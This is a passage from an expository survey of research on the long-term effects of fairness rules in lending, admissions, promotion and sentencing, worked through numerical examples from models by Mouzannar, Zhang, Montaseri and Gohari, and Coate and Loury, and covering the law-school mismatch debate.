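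Suppose A is 80% of the population, so the institution over-accepts. Per 100 people, its first-round profit is 36 instead of 54. By the third round it has more than made up the difference, and eventually it earns 100 per round instead of 80. If only selections of qualified people affect a group's qualifications, over-acceptance doesn't improve B's. The institution ends up accepting everybody in B although none is qualified, and its profit falls to 20.

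An institution could not tell from its past records which of these outcomes to expect. Under the unconstrained policy, everyone it selects is qualified, so the two meanings of s coincide and the groups behave the same way under either one. Only evidence on how people respond when a standard changes could distinguish the two meanings.

### The mismatch dispute

The mismatch hypothesis is another argument against accepting people from B who do not meet the usual standard. It holds that students who enter a selective school with much weaker preparation than their classmates may do worse than they would have at a less selective one, so preferences in admission can reduce the number who end up qualified. Richard Sander made this argument about Black students at American law schools in 2004. Mouzannar and colleagues suggest that both sides of the dispute that followed can be right, depending on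 whether over-acceptance brings the groups' qualifications together. The comparison is loose, because their model has a single institution and the people it rejects go nowhere else, whereas the students in Sander's argument would have gone to another law school.

The case for mismatch relies heavily on the bar exam, which American law graduates must normally pass to practise. *Mismatch and Bar Passage*, by Sander and Robert Steinbuch, recounts the original argument. Black students received the largest preferences on average, tended to have very low grades, and were far more likely than others to fail the bar even after several attempts. Sander attributed the low grades entirely to preferences and concluded from simulations that the number of Black lawyers would probably rise if preferences ended.

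The two authors later compared students with similar scores at different schools. Among students who scored 150 to 152 on the law school admission test, 22% at UCLA passed the bar on their first attempt, compared with 51% at the less selective University of California, Davis, and 79% at the University of Arkansas at Little Rock, according to the ABA Journal. Sander now estimates that mismatch explains two-thirds to three-quarters of the gap in first-time pass rates between Black and white graduates. His estimate appears in *Law-School "Mismatch" Is Worse Than We Thought*, published by Students for Fair Admissions, a group that campaigns against racial preferences.

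These comparisons between schools are suggestive but hard to interpret. California and Arkansas have their own bar exams and pass marks, which may explain part of the difference between them. Comparing UCLA with Davis largely avoids this problem, but students with the same test score may still differ in other ways that affected where they enrolled.

Rothstein and Yoon (2006), in *Mismatch in Law School*, find much less support for the mismatch hypothesis. In their data, Black students got better jobs than white students with similar credentials. They find possible harm to graduation and bar passage only among students in the bottom fifth of entering credentials, and warn that selection bias may distort that result. Their *Affirmative Action in Law School Admissions* concludes that ending preferences would sharply reduce the number of Black lawyers, because it would exclude many more potentially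 successful students than it would help through better matching.

This part of the dispute depends on how the change in the pass rate compares with the change in the number of students. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 Black students enter law school and 50 become lawyers. If ending preferences reduced the number of entrants to 80, more than 62.5% of them would have to become lawyers for the total to rise, so the pass rate could increase while the number of lawyers fell.

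The same caution applies to evidence from California, where Proposition 209 banned racial preferences at public colleges. Arcidiacono, Aucejo and colleagues report in *Affirmative Action and University Fit* that graduation rates in the University of California system rose by 4.4% afterwards. They also found that some campuses do better with well-prepared students and others with less-prepared ones, and that the match matters most for the least prepared. This fits fairly well with Rothstein and Yoon's result, since both place any mismatch effect mainly among the least-prepared students. A review by Arcidiacono and Lovenheim (2016), *Affirmative Action and the Quality-Fit Trade-Off*, weighs the benefits of a better institution against those of a closer fit, so preferences can help or harm depending on which benefits are larger.

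Settling the mismatch question would still leave part of f1 and f0 unknown, because the studies follow students who have already enrolled, while Mouzannar and colleagues' model also depends on how the next cohort reacts to seeing more people from their group admitted. A policy could harm some of the students it admits and still raise q_B by encouraging younger ones, or the reverse.

### Fines instead of strict parity

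Regulators may fine an institution for unequal selection rates without requiring exact equality. *Impact of Fairness Regulations on Institutions' Policies and Population Qualifications* (Montaseri and Gohari, 2024) studies such penalties. It allows any finite number of qualification levels, while the model by Mouzannar and colleagues has two.

A fine has no effect unless it exceeds the cost of the cheapest way to narrow the gap. With the earlier stakes and A at 60% of the population, rejecting qualified people from A costs 0.6 per unit of gap, and accepting unqualified people from B costs 1.2. A fine proportional to the gap therefore changes nothing if it is below 0.6 per unit. Above that, the decision-maker rejects qualified people from A until the gap closes. If the fine instead grows with the square of the gap, each further reduction saves less as the gap shrinks, so no finite fine of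 this kind produces complete parity.

In this model, people's qualifications change according to their current level and whether the institution selected them. Group selection rates have no direct effect. Montaseri and Gohari prove that, without a fine, the groups always converge if every change of level has some chance of happening. Two people at the same level get the same decision and have the same prospects, whichever group they belong to, so the difference between the groups gradually disappears. In Mouzannar and colleagues' model, groups can reach separate equilibria because people react to their group's selection rate.

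A fine can prevent this convergence. In Montaseri and Gohari's example, people are worth −2, −1 or +2 to the institution, and the groups are equally large. At the start, 60% of A and 40% of B are at +2, with 10% of each group at −1. Selection affects only people at −1, raising their chance of falling to −2 and lowering their chance of improving. With a fine of 0.7 per unit of gap, the institution gains by selecting B's people at −1 but not those at −2. It does not select A's people at −1, and they do better as a result.

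The fine narrows the gap in selection rates from 20 percentage points to 10 in the first round, but the gap then grows to 13.3 and stays there. The gap in the share of people at +2 grows from 20 points to 23.3. Without the fine, both gaps would have disappeared.

The example needs at least three levels. With two levels and the same kind of individual response, the next gap is always the current gap multiplied by a weighted average of differences between transition rates. Each difference is smaller than one in absolute value, so the groups converge under any fine. With a third level, the institution can single out a particular set of people in B for treatment that harms them, while leaving similar people in A alone.

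Montaseri and Gohari also give conditions that rule out such results. The groups converge under any fine if every possible change of level is likely enough. With three levels, this means each change has a chance above one in six. This condition is demanding because even people at the bottom must have that chance of reaching the top in one round, whether or not the institution selects them.

Another, more plausible condition is that people move at most one level at a time, and that selection never lowers their chance of moving up or raises their chance of moving down. There is then only one equilibrium, and the groups are equally qualified in it. The proof doesn't show that the groups always reach it, although they did in all 100 of the paper's simulations with randomly chosen responses.

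Steady or rising profits don't reliably show that the groups are becoming equal. If selection improves people's qualifications on average, or at least doesn't lower them, the institution's profit after paying the fine never falls from one round to the next. But if B starts with no qualified people and the fine is too low, the institution may never select anyone from B, and the groups may never become equal.

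To see how often a fine might backfire, Montaseri and Gohari took starting grades from a dataset of about 20,000 American law students, published in 1998, and counted anyone with an average below 3 as unqualified. They generated 20 random sets of transition rates. A moderate fine left the gap in selection rates wider than at the start in 7 of them. Because the transition rates were not measured from real people, the result shows that a fine can backfire without a carefully chosen example, but not how often it would in practice.

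### Chance gaps that become permanent

All of these results assume groups large enough for luck to average out. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (Pokharel, Sen and colleagues, 2025) instead follows individuals in two groups that start out identical. A college with a fixed number of places admits "high-type" people first and shares the places fairly between the groups. Anyone who attends has a high chance of being a high type in the next generation. High types who miss out have a much lower chance, and others who miss out have none.

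On average, both groups return to the same share of high types. If college has places for 30% of the population and succeeds with 90% of its students, that share is 27%. But chance keeps creating new gaps between the groups. With only ten people in each group and places for a tenth of the population, the largest gap over 100 generations came close to the maximum possible, with almost all the high types in one group. With 100 people in each group, the largest gap was still about half that. Such gaps are small in large university systems, but Pokharel and colleagues point out that promotions and prestigious fellowships often involve few people. The gaps also last longer when college is more effective, because the leading group's high types are admitted first and most of them remain high types.

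The groups stop returning to equality if the leading group has even a small advantage. Pokharel and colleagues suppose that people who miss out on college are slightly more likely to become or remain high types if their group currently has more high types than the other, perhaps because they have better-connected friends and relatives. This violates Mouzannar and colleagues' assumption that people respond only to what happens within their own group, since the boost depends on which group is ahead.

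With the same college and a boost of three percentage points, the equations settle at about 35% high types in the leading group and 20% in the other. With a boost of 15 points, the trailing group ends up with no high types and no college places. Pokharel and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with a continuous measure of ability, where a small boost gave the leading group about 60% of the places on average. The groups start out the same and the college treats them alike, so early luck decides which one leads.

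## Hidden qualifications and groups that respond differently

In Mouzannar and colleagues' model, the institution sees exactly who is qualified, and the two groups respond to selection in the same way. Zhang and colleagues drop both assumptions. Their institution sees only a score, and groups A and B can differ in how their members score and in how they respond to a decision. However, people in this model respond only to the decision about themselves, not to how many others from their group were selected.

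*Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* points out that scores also play a different role here than in the credit-score model. Liu and colleagues fix the chance of repayment at each score and let people's scores change, whereas Zhang and colleagues fix how qualified and unqualified people score and let people's qualifications change. In Zhang and colleagues' model, a given score therefore indicates a higher chance of being qualified as more of the group becomes qualified, as it did for the middle band in the first worked example.

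### Where a group settles

Each group has four transition rates, written as T with two digits. The first digit is 1 if the person is qualified now and 0 if not. The second is 1 if the institution accepts the person and 0 if it rejects them. So T01 is the chance that an unqualified person becomes qualified after an acceptance, and T10 is the chance that a qualified person stays qualified after a rejection.

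Let g1 be the average chance that a group's qualified people are still qualified next round, and g0 the average chance that its unqualified people become qualified. Both depend on whom the institution accepts:

g1 = T11 × (share of the qualified it accepts) + T10 × (share of the qualified it rejects)

g0 = T01 × (share of the unqualified it accepts) + T00 × (share of the unqualified it rejects)

As before, next q = q × g1 + (1 − q) × g0. At an equilibrium, next q equals q, which means that

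q × (1 − g1) = (1 − q) × g0.

The left side is the share of the group that loses its qualification in a round, and the right side is the share that gains one. Dividing both sides by q × g0 gives the equilibrium condition:

(1 − q)/q = (1 − g1)/g0.

When the lender in the first worked example accepts only the top band, g1 is 0.9 × 60% + 0.7 × 40%, or 82%, and g0 is 0.3 × 10% + 0.1 × 90%, or 12%. The right side is then 18/12, or 1.5. The group settles at 1.5 unqualified people for every qualified one, so q is 40%, the same level at which group B got stuck.

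The condition can have more than one solution because g1 and g0 depend on the cut-off, which depends on q. When a group's qualification rate is higher, an applicant from that group with a given score is more likely to be qualified, so a profit-maximising institution chooses a lower cut-off.

### Acceptance that helps and acceptance that discourages

Zhang and colleagues call the two opposing effects of acceptance "leg-up" and "lack of motivation". Leg-up dominates if accepted people are at least as likely as rejected people to be qualified next round, both among those qualified now (T11 ≥ T10) and among those not (T01 ≥ T00). Lack of motivation dominates if both inequalities are reversed. Only field evidence can show which case is more common.

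When acceptance helps, a group with a higher qualification rate faces a lower cut-off, gets more acceptances and improves further. This feedback gave the first worked example two stable equilibria. Zhang and colleagues assume only one equilibrium in their results on fairness rules, which they can guarantee if acceptance and rejection have sufficiently similar effects. Their theorems therefore leave out some of the cases in which decisions matter most, including the first example.

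When acceptance discourages people, a group that improves faces a lower cut-off and then becomes less qualified again. With no fairness rule, only one equilibrium is then possible, but the group may never settle there. Suppose that acceptance lowers a qualified person's chance of staying qualified from 90% to 50%, and an unqualified person's chance of becoming qualified from 60% to 10%. The lender and the three score bands are the same as before. If q is 45%, the lender accepts only the top band, and q rises to 60%. The lender then accepts the middle band too, and q falls to 48%. The lender goes back to accepting only the top band, q returns to 60%, and the cycle repeats forever. A finely graded score would create an equilibrium near 50%, but q could keep alternating between values above and below it.

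The two effects can also be mixed, for instance if acceptance helps unqualified people but makes qualified people complacent. Zhang and colleagues draw no general conclusion about fairness rules in such cases, because small changes in the scores or transition rates can reverse the result.

### Fairness rules when the groups differ

Two groups can end up equally qualified without any fairness rule even if their scores are distributed differently. Zhang and colleagues prove that imposing demographic parity or equal opportunity then makes the groups unequal. With no rule, the institution uses the most profitable cut-off for each group. Unless those cut-offs already satisfy the rule, the institution has to become stricter with one group and more lenient with the other. This changes g1 and g0 in opposite directions in the two groups, so their qualification rates move apart. If the groups' scores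 have the same distributions, the most profitable cut-offs already satisfy both rules when q_A equals q_B, so the groups stay equal.

In this invented example, groups A and B are equally large, scores are either high or low, and the lender gains as much from a qualified borrower as it loses on an unqualified one. In both groups, 20% of unqualified people score high. Among qualified people, 90% score high in A but only 60% in B, perhaps because the test suits B badly. Qualified people have a 75% chance of staying qualified whatever the lender decides. Unqualified people have a 45% chance of becoming qualified if they get a loan and a 20% chance if they don't. With no fairness rule, the lender accepts only high scorers, and both groups settle at 50% qualified.

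Under equal opportunity, the lender's cheapest way to comply is to reject a third of A's high scorers. Fewer of A's unqualified people then benefit from a loan, and q_A falls to 48%. Under demographic parity, the cheapest way is to accept some of B's low scorers, and q_B rises to 54%. Both rules make q_A and q_B unequal, and Zhang and colleagues describe such results as harm, but in this example demographic parity raises q_B and leaves q_A unchanged.

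The next theorem covers groups with the same score distributions but different transition rates. Zhang and colleagues give the example of college admission by test scores, where richer applicants can afford to do more to improve their scores after a rejection. Without a fairness rule, the institution sets a higher cut-off for B because q_B is lower. Both fairness rules lower B's cut-off and raise A's. If acceptance helps people, q_B rises and q_A falls, so the gap narrows. If acceptance discourages them, the opposite happens and the gap widens. B does not overtake A in either case.

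Zhang and colleagues also simulated this with bell-shaped score distributions and nine sets of randomly generated transition rates for each effect. The table shows the final gap between the groups, in percentage points, for four of the sets.

| Effect of acceptance | No rule | Equal opportunity | Demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps | 61.3 | 48.7 | 36.1 |
| Helps | 58.8 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| Discourages | 18.5 | 21.1 | 28.0 |
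| Discourages | 38.6 | 41.5 | 43.4 |

Demographic parity changed the gap more than equal opportunity did in all 18 sets, so it is better for equality if acceptance helps and worse if acceptance discourages. Neither rule closed the gap in any set. Where the gap narrowed, it was partly because group A declined. An institution could avoid that decline by pursuing a fairness goal that never reduces either group's acceptance rate, such as improving the position of the worse-off group, which Valdrighi and colleagues call Rawlsian.

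In the remaining theorem, both groups have the same transition rates, and acceptance makes people more likely to be qualified later. Qualified people score alike in both groups, but B's unqualified people tend to score lower than A's. With no fairness rule, q_A ends up higher than q_B if the profit on a qualified person is large enough relative to the loss on an unqualified one. This is because more of A's unqualified people clear the cut-off, and acceptance helps some of them become qualified.

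Equal opportunity always narrows this gap. Qualified people score alike in both groups, so the rule results in a single cut-off. B can't overtake A, because at any shared cut-off the institution still accepts a larger share of A's unqualified people.

Demographic parity narrows A's lead, eliminates it or puts B ahead, depending on the transition rates. Suppose the groups are equally qualified at some moment. B's scores are lower overall, so the institution has to set a lower cut-off for B to equalise selection rates. It then accepts more qualified people, and correspondingly fewer unqualified people, from B than from A. B therefore moves ahead if acceptance helps qualified people more than unqualified people (T11 − T10 > T01 − T00). If acceptance helps unqualified people more, A stays ahead. If it helps both by the same amount, the groups end up equal because only the selection rate matters.

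In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, demographic parity came very close to equalising the groups' qualifications, although it sometimes reversed which group was behind. It put B ahead in five of nine sets of transition rates, but never by more than 0.06 percentage points. In the other four, A's lead was at most 0.18 points. In one of those four, the gap was 26 points with no rule and 17 under equal opportunity.

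### When no cut-off can equalise the groups

Large differences in transition rates can make equality impossible under any acceptance policy. If the institution rejects everyone in a group, g1 is T10 and g0 is T00, so the equilibrium condition gives

q = T00/(T00 + 1 − T10).

If it accepts everyone, the same formula applies with T01 and T11. The table uses invented rates under which acceptance helps both groups.

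| Group | T00 | T01 | T10 | T11 | q if it rejects everyone | q if it accepts everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 33% | 80% |
| B | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 8% | 25% |
| B with more support after acceptance | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 8% | 50% |

Every other equilibrium lies between these extremes, because g1 is always an average of T10 and T11, and g0 is always an average of T00 and T01. So q_A cannot settle below 33%, and q_B cannot settle above 25% without the extra support. Even if the institution rejected everyone in A and accepted everyone in B, a gap of eight percentage points would remain. A more accurate score would not close this gap, because the limits apply however the institution chooses people.

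Zhang and colleagues prove that threshold policies can make the groups equally qualified if and only if these ranges overlap. Their result covers groups in which acceptance either helps everyone or discourages everyone. They state the ranges as values of (1 − q)/q, the number of unqualified people for each qualified one, which runs from 0.25 to 2 for A and from 3 to 12 for B. The qualification rate is 1 divided by one plus this value, so 0.25 corresponds to 1/1.25, or 80%. The obstacle does not arise in Montaseri and Gohari's model, where the groups have the same transition rates.

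One remedy is to raise B's transition rates, for instance by training B's new borrowers. In the table's last row, a support programme raises T01 from 0.1 to 0.2 and T11 from 0.7 to 0.8. B can then reach any qualification rate from 8% to 50%, which overlaps with A's range between 33% and 50%. With the three score bands from the first example, the lender could bring both groups to 50% by accepting everyone in B and only the top band in A.

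A lender that maximises profit would not do so. If A starts at 60% and B at 30%, the unconstrained lender from the first example brings A to 68%. Without the support programme, B falls to 8% because the lender eventually stops accepting anyone from the group. With the programme, B falls to 15%. The programme makes equality possible but has little effect under this lender, because B's members benefit from the support only if they get a loan, and few of them do.

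Support for people the lender rejects would help B more. Suppose a programme gives them the same prospects borrowers in B had originally, so that T00 rises to 0.1 and T10 to 0.7. Then q_B settles at 25% whatever the lender decides, so the groups still can't become equal. The support that raises q_B most under the existing lender may therefore not make equality possible.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, when there is a single equilibrium, raising any of a group's transition rates raises the qualification rate at which that group settles. They recommend supporting both accepted and rejected people. They also show that an institution can raise both groups' qualification rates while obeying a fairness rule by moving both cut-offs away from the most profitable levels, lowering them if acceptance helps people qualify and raising them if acceptance discourages people. This reduces profit in the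 current round but can increase it in the long run.

One reviewer considered these interventions the weakest part of the paper. The reviewer objected that the equality result doesn't show what is lost in reaching equality, and that a policy can often reach it by making everyone worse off. In the example, equality at 50% would mean bringing group A down from 68%. The reviewer also argued that an institution does not control transition rates. A bank could pay for training, but much of what happens to people after a rejection depends on schools, families and other employers.

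### Simulated borrowers and defendants

Zhang and colleagues applied the model to the 2003 credit scores that Liu and colleagues had used. White borrowers (group A) made up 88% of the simulated population and had a repayment rate of 76%, while black borrowers (group B) made up 12% and had a rate of 34%. Zhang and colleagues assumed that acceptance helps, citing research on group lending in which training and leadership among borrowers improved repayment. In one set of simulations, both groups had the same transition rates. T00 was fixed at 0.1 and T11 at 0.9, while T10 and T01 each took five values from 0.1 to 0.9.

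Raising T01 always increased repayment rates. With no rule, B remained behind because the groups' scores differed, even though both groups responded to decisions in the same way. Demographic parity generally equalised the groups. The effect of equal opportunity depended on T10, the chance that rejected creditworthy applicants remain creditworthy. The rule also equalised the groups when T10 was high, but when T10 was low, it made the gap worse as T01 rose. The theorem that equal opportunity always narrows the gap assumes that qualified people in both groups have the same scores, which is probably not true of these data.

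In a second set of simulations, B had lower transition rates than A, and the gap grew. But at the lowest rates Zhang and colleagues tried for each group, B could have settled anywhere from 11% to 67% and A from 42% to 82%. These ranges overlap, so suitable cut-offs for each group could have made the groups equal.

The other simulations used records of 5,278 people from COMPAS, a tool American courts use to predict reoffending. Here, "qualified" means that a person reoffends, so a lower rate is better, and "acceptance" means imprisonment. The starting reoffending rates were 52.3% for black defendants and 39.1% for white defendants. Zhang and colleagues treated everyone as one population and varied the transition rates to study whether the reoffending rate would settle.

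If prison made people less likely to reoffend, the reoffending rate kept oscillating with 29% of the sets of transition rates. Courts imprisoned more people when reoffending was high, which reduced reoffending, and then imprisoned fewer, so it rose again. The share of sets with oscillation fell to 12% when Zhang and colleagues raised the risk level at which courts imprison people from 50% to 80%, and rose to 36% when they lowered it from 50% to 20%. The reoffending rate did not oscillate if prison made people more likely to reoffend.

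Among the cases that settled down, the lower risk level always produced less reoffending in the long run if prison reduced reoffending. If prison increased reoffending, the higher risk level produced less in 99% of these cases.

Zhang and colleagues considered the first assumption, that prison reduces reoffending, the right one for this setting. Two reviewers disagreed, citing studies suggesting that imprisonment can increase reoffending. One also pointed out that courts use COMPAS to decide on detention before trial, not prison sentences. The simulations show that oscillation can occur with realistic data on individuals, but they provide no evidence about which prison policy would work.

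### What the institution would have to know

Both simulations start from real records, but their transition rates are invented because Zhang and colleagues had no data that followed the same people through repeated decisions. They warn that transition rates are extremely hard to measure and that small changes in them can sometimes reverse a conclusion. T00 and T10 are especially hard to estimate because they describe people the institution rejected, and it can't tell which of the two rates applies to a given person.

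The model also assumes that the institution knows the exact chance that a person with a given score is qualified. A real lender has to estimate that chance mostly from the people it has accepted. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* proves that equal qualification rates among accepted people do not guarantee equal rates in the whole groups. An automated lender trained to close the gap among accepted people may only learn to accept similar people from each group.

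Filling in the missing outcomes with predictions can also hide part of the gap. Suppose that the true gap is 30 points and that the lender rejects 30% of A and 75% of B, as in the first worked example. Suppose also that it overestimates the repayment rate of the people it rejects by 10 points in both groups. Because it relies on predictions for more of B, it overestimates q_B by 7.5 points and q_A by only 3, so the gap appears to be 25.5 points.

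Another reviewer doubted that a person's qualification in the next round depends only on their present qualification and the latest decision, since lenders often look at a history of loans and refusals. Someone several banks have refused may respond differently from someone refused for the first time. In the model, both people have the same transition rates if they belong to the same group and are equally qualified now.

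## Workers who decide whether to invest in skills

Transition rates describe how people respond to decisions but not why. In economic models, the response usually arises because workers decide, before any employer assesses them, whether a better job is worth the training it requires. Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, combined this choice with Arrow's idea that employers' beliefs can be self-confirming. They asked whether a law requiring employers to promote both groups at the same rate would end such beliefs. They prove that it can, but also that it can leave group B less qualified than before, even when the two groups start out identical.

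### The worker's choice and the employer's standard

Each worker in the model decides whether to become qualified, which might mean studying hard at school or developing good work habits. Some find this harder than others, but the spread of difficulty is the same in both groups. After deciding, the worker meets an employer, who sees the worker's group and a test score but can't see whether the worker is qualified. The employer then either promotes the worker to a demanding job or assigns a basic one that anyone can do. All workers want the promotion, qualified or not. The employer gains from promoting a qualified worker and loses from promoting an unqualified one.

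Coate and Loury assume that pay depends only on the job, because paying two groups differently for the same work is illegal and fairly easy to detect, whereas bias in promotions is harder to spot.

As in Zhang and colleagues' model, the employer promotes everyone whose score reaches a cut-off, here called the standard, and sets a lower standard for a group it believes is better qualified. The models differ in how workers react to the standard. Here, workers care about how much training would raise their chance of promotion, and that increase can be small even when the chance itself is high.

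In this invented example, scores run from 0 to 1. The chance of scoring below any value s is s² for a qualified worker and 2s − s² for an unqualified worker.

| Standard | Qualified workers promoted | Unqualified workers promoted | Increase in chance from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| 0.3 | 91% | 49% | 42 points |
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% | 50 points |
| 0.8 | 36% | 4% | 32 points |
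| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

Workers gain nothing from training if employers hire everyone or no one. As the hiring standard rises between these extremes, the incentive to train rises to a single peak and then falls. Coate and Loury prove that this pattern holds as long as higher scores are better evidence of being qualified. The incentive is greatest when the standard is set at the score that qualified and unqualified workers are equally likely to get. Lowering a stricter standard towards that score therefore encourages training, but lowering it further discourages training.

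### How identical groups end up unequal

Suppose that promotion is worth 1 to a worker, and that an employer gains as much from promoting a qualified worker as it loses from promoting an unqualified one. With the scores above, the employer then profits most by setting its standard for a group at 1 − q, where q is the share of the group it believes is qualified. Suppose also that, in both groups, training costs 0.2 for 20% of workers, 0.4 for 50%, and 0.6 for 30%.

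If employers believe that 70% of group A is qualified, they set a standard of 0.3. Training then raises a worker's chance of promotion by 42 points, so it is worth 0.42. Everyone whose training cost is 0.2 or 0.4 trains, which is 70% of the group, as employers believed. If employers believe that only 20% of group B is qualified, they set a standard of 0.8. Training is then worth 0.32, so only the 20% of workers with the lowest cost train, which again matches what employers believed. Employers promote 78% of A and 10% of B.

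Coate and Loury define an equilibrium as a pair of employer beliefs, one about each group, that are self-confirming in this way. When more than one belief about a group can be self-confirming, two identical groups can stay unequal indefinitely. If training always costs something, the belief that nobody in a group is qualified is also self-confirming, because employers who hold it promote no one from the group, so nobody in it has a reason to train.

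The inequality is also wasteful. If employers believed that 70% of B was qualified, B's workers would have a better chance of promotion and employers would have better workers to choose from. But no single employer can bring this about by relaxing its own standard, because workers don't know which employer they will meet, so they decide whether to invest in skills based on the standards employers generally set. Even an employer that understood this would therefore still set a stricter standard for B.

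The simplest remedy would be to require employers to make the same decision about workers with the same score. Both groups would then have the same reason to train and would become equally qualified. But to enforce this rule, a regulator would have to see everything the employer sees. Coate and Loury give the example of an outsider trying to judge whether a university applied the same standard in two tenure decisions. They therefore study a mandate that employers promote the same share of each group, known as demographic parity, which a regulator can check from promotion figures alone.

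### When equal promotion rates remove the stereotype

When employers raise the standard for promotion, fewer workers in a group reach it, which lowers the share promoted. But if the old standard was lenient, the change also encourages more people to train, which raises the share because qualified workers score better.

Proposition 2 in the paper covers the case in which a higher standard always lowers the share promoted, once workers have adjusted to it. Two groups with the same promotion rate must then face the same standard. They respond to it in the same way, so they are equally qualified. No equilibrium under the mandate therefore includes a negative stereotype, and employers would have no reason to change their behaviour if the mandate ended.

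This condition fails in the example. If B is a tiny minority, employers can comply by keeping A's standard at about 0.3 and lowering B's from 0.8 to about 0.14. A qualified worker in B then has a 98% chance of promotion and an unqualified one 74%, so training is worth only 0.24. Employers now promote 78% of both groups, but q_B is still 20%. Most workers in B still don't train, now because promotion is too easy to get rather than too hard.

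Coate and Loury offer a rule of thumb for when the condition in Proposition 2 holds. A mandate removes the stereotype if the test reveals little about who has trained, or if training is a poor investment for the average worker even when the incentive is strongest. In both cases, changing the standard affects training too little to outweigh the direct effect on promotions.

They work this out for two distributions of costs. If costs are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, it is enough that unqualified workers are less than twice as likely as qualified ones to get the lowest score. If costs follow an exponential distribution, in which low costs are common and high ones increasingly rare, they can be up to 8.4 times as likely. The risk is therefore greatest where tests are accurate and the job is well worth training for, conditions most people would consider favourable.

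The proposition guarantees that the groups become equal, but not that either benefits. Coate and Loury warn that a mandate could lower employers' opinion of A instead of raising their opinion of B, leaving both groups worse off. The lending rules in the first worked example equalised the groups at 40% in much the same way.

### The patronising equilibrium

To show how badly a mandate can go wrong, Coate and Loury use a test with three possible results. Only qualified workers can pass and only unqualified workers can fail, but either kind can get an unclear result. The figures here are for one case of their example. Qualified workers get an unclear result with probability 0.3, and unqualified workers with probability 0.2. Employers gain 1 from promoting a qualified worker and lose 3 from promoting an unqualified one. Promotion is worth 0.9 to the worker. Workers' training costs are spread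 evenly between 0 and 1, so the share of a group that trains equals the value of training to its members.

Employers always promote workers who pass and, without a mandate, never promote those who fail. They promote workers with unclear results only if at least three-quarters of them are likely to be qualified, which is true when more than two-thirds of the group is qualified.

If employers give workers with unclear results the benefit of the doubt, training raises the chance of promotion from 20% to 100% and is worth 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. If they don't, training raises the chance from zero to 70% and is worth 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63. So 72% of a group trains under the lenient policy and 63% under the strict one. The first figure is above two-thirds and the second is below, so each policy leads to a training rate that justifies it. If employers apply the lenient policy to group A and the strict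 one to group B, they promote 77.6% of A and 44.1% of B.

At this stage, looking only at promoted workers would give the wrong impression of the groups. Every promoted worker from B is qualified, compared with 93% of those from A, because B's workers had to pass the test outright. Fang and Moro describe a later model by Roland Fryer in which this kind of difference leads employers who first discriminated against B to favour it in later promotions.

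Suppose a mandate requires equal promotion rates and B makes up less than about 5.6% of workers. Employers first promote everyone in B with an unclear result, which raises B's promotion rate to 70.4%. To reach 77.6%, they also promote some B workers who failed, which Coate and Loury call patronising them. Employers have to promote a share (0.72 − q)/(1 − q) of B's failing workers, where q is B's current qualification rate.

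A worker in B who trains is now certain of promotion. One who doesn't train misses out only by failing the test, which has a chance of 0.8, and then not being among the failing workers whom the employer promotes. Multiplying the chance of missing out by the value of the job gives what training is worth, and therefore the share of B that trains:

next q = 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.28/(1 − q) = 0.2016/(1 − q).

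| Rounds under the mandate | Share of B qualified | Failing workers from B promoted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 24% |
| 1 | 54% | 38% |
| 2 | 44% | 50% |
| 3 | 36% | 56% |
| 4 | 32% | 59% |
| Eventually | 28% | 61% |

As fewer of B's workers train, employers have to promote more of those who fail, which gives the next workers even less reason to train. Employers promote 77.6% of each group throughout, so a regulator checking promotion rates would see full compliance even as q_B falls from 63% to 28% and q_A stays at 72%.

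The formula has another equilibrium at 72%, where B has caught up with A and employers patronise neither group. This equilibrium is unstable. If B's rate were 71%, it would fall to 69.5% in the next round and keep falling to 28%.

The two equilibria are always q_A and 1 − q_A. If B starts below A, it settles at the lower one, so B catches up with A only if no more than half of A is qualified. If the job were worth only 0.6, A's rate under the lenient policy would be 48%. B would then climb slowly from 42% to 48% under the mandate, provided employers' stakes had initially led them to treat the groups differently. The rule of thumb gives the same answer, because training would be worth at most 0.48 but would cost the average worker 0.5.

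Under the mandate, B's workers are much more likely to get the good job than before, and fewer of them pay for training. On these figures, they end up better off on average than A's workers, who have the same chance of promotion but spend more on training. Employers lose about 1.2 per worker from B. The mandate also harms B's reputation, because employers now rightly believe that B's workers are less qualified. If the mandate ended, employers would go back to the strict policy.

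### Why B's small size matters

Employers can also close the gap by refusing some of A's workers with unclear results. About 79% of those workers are qualified, so refusing one costs an employer 0.18 on average, whereas promoting a failing worker from B costs 3. But if B is 5% of the workforce, A is 19 times as large, and the employer must refuse 19 workers from A to narrow the gap in promotion rates as much as promoting one more worker from B would. Those refusals cost about 3.4, so patronising B is cheaper. The two costs are equal when A is 17 times as large as B, which makes B 5.6% of the workforce.

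With B at 10% of the workforce, the same mandate removes the stereotype. Employers promote everyone in B with an unclear result, and they refuse promotion to about a quarter of A's workers with unclear results rather than promote anyone who failed. In the next round, 72% of B and just under 70% of A are qualified. The lead then alternates between the groups as the gap shrinks, and both soon settle at 72%, whereas the same mandate pushes a slightly smaller minority down to 28%.

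Coate and Loury describe the general effect of a mandate as a small tax on each promotion from A and a subsidy for each promotion from B. The smaller B is, the larger the subsidy is relative to the tax. B's size mattered in a similar way in the credit-score model and in Mouzannar and colleagues' model, but the harm in those models came from defaults or from an assumed response to selection, whereas here it comes from workers who correctly judge that training has become less useful.

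The problem does not depend on the artificial three-result test, because Coate and Loury's main theorem covers smooth distributions of scores and costs. A patronising equilibrium exists for some stakes and job values if A is a large enough majority and if, over some range, raising a lenient standard would increase the share promoted. The theorem doesn't establish how common such conditions are. Employers in the model can also comply only by changing their standards. Coate and Loury say that their analysis fits programmes that set targets for results better than programmes that change how employers hire and promote.

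### When training costs more for one group

So far the groups have differed only in employers' beliefs about them. Coate and Loury also consider groups with different training costs, perhaps because B's schools are worse. Employers' view of B is then realistic, and changing their beliefs could not remove the difference between the groups. Preferential promotion can widen the gap in qualifications even when the condition in Proposition 2 holds for both groups.

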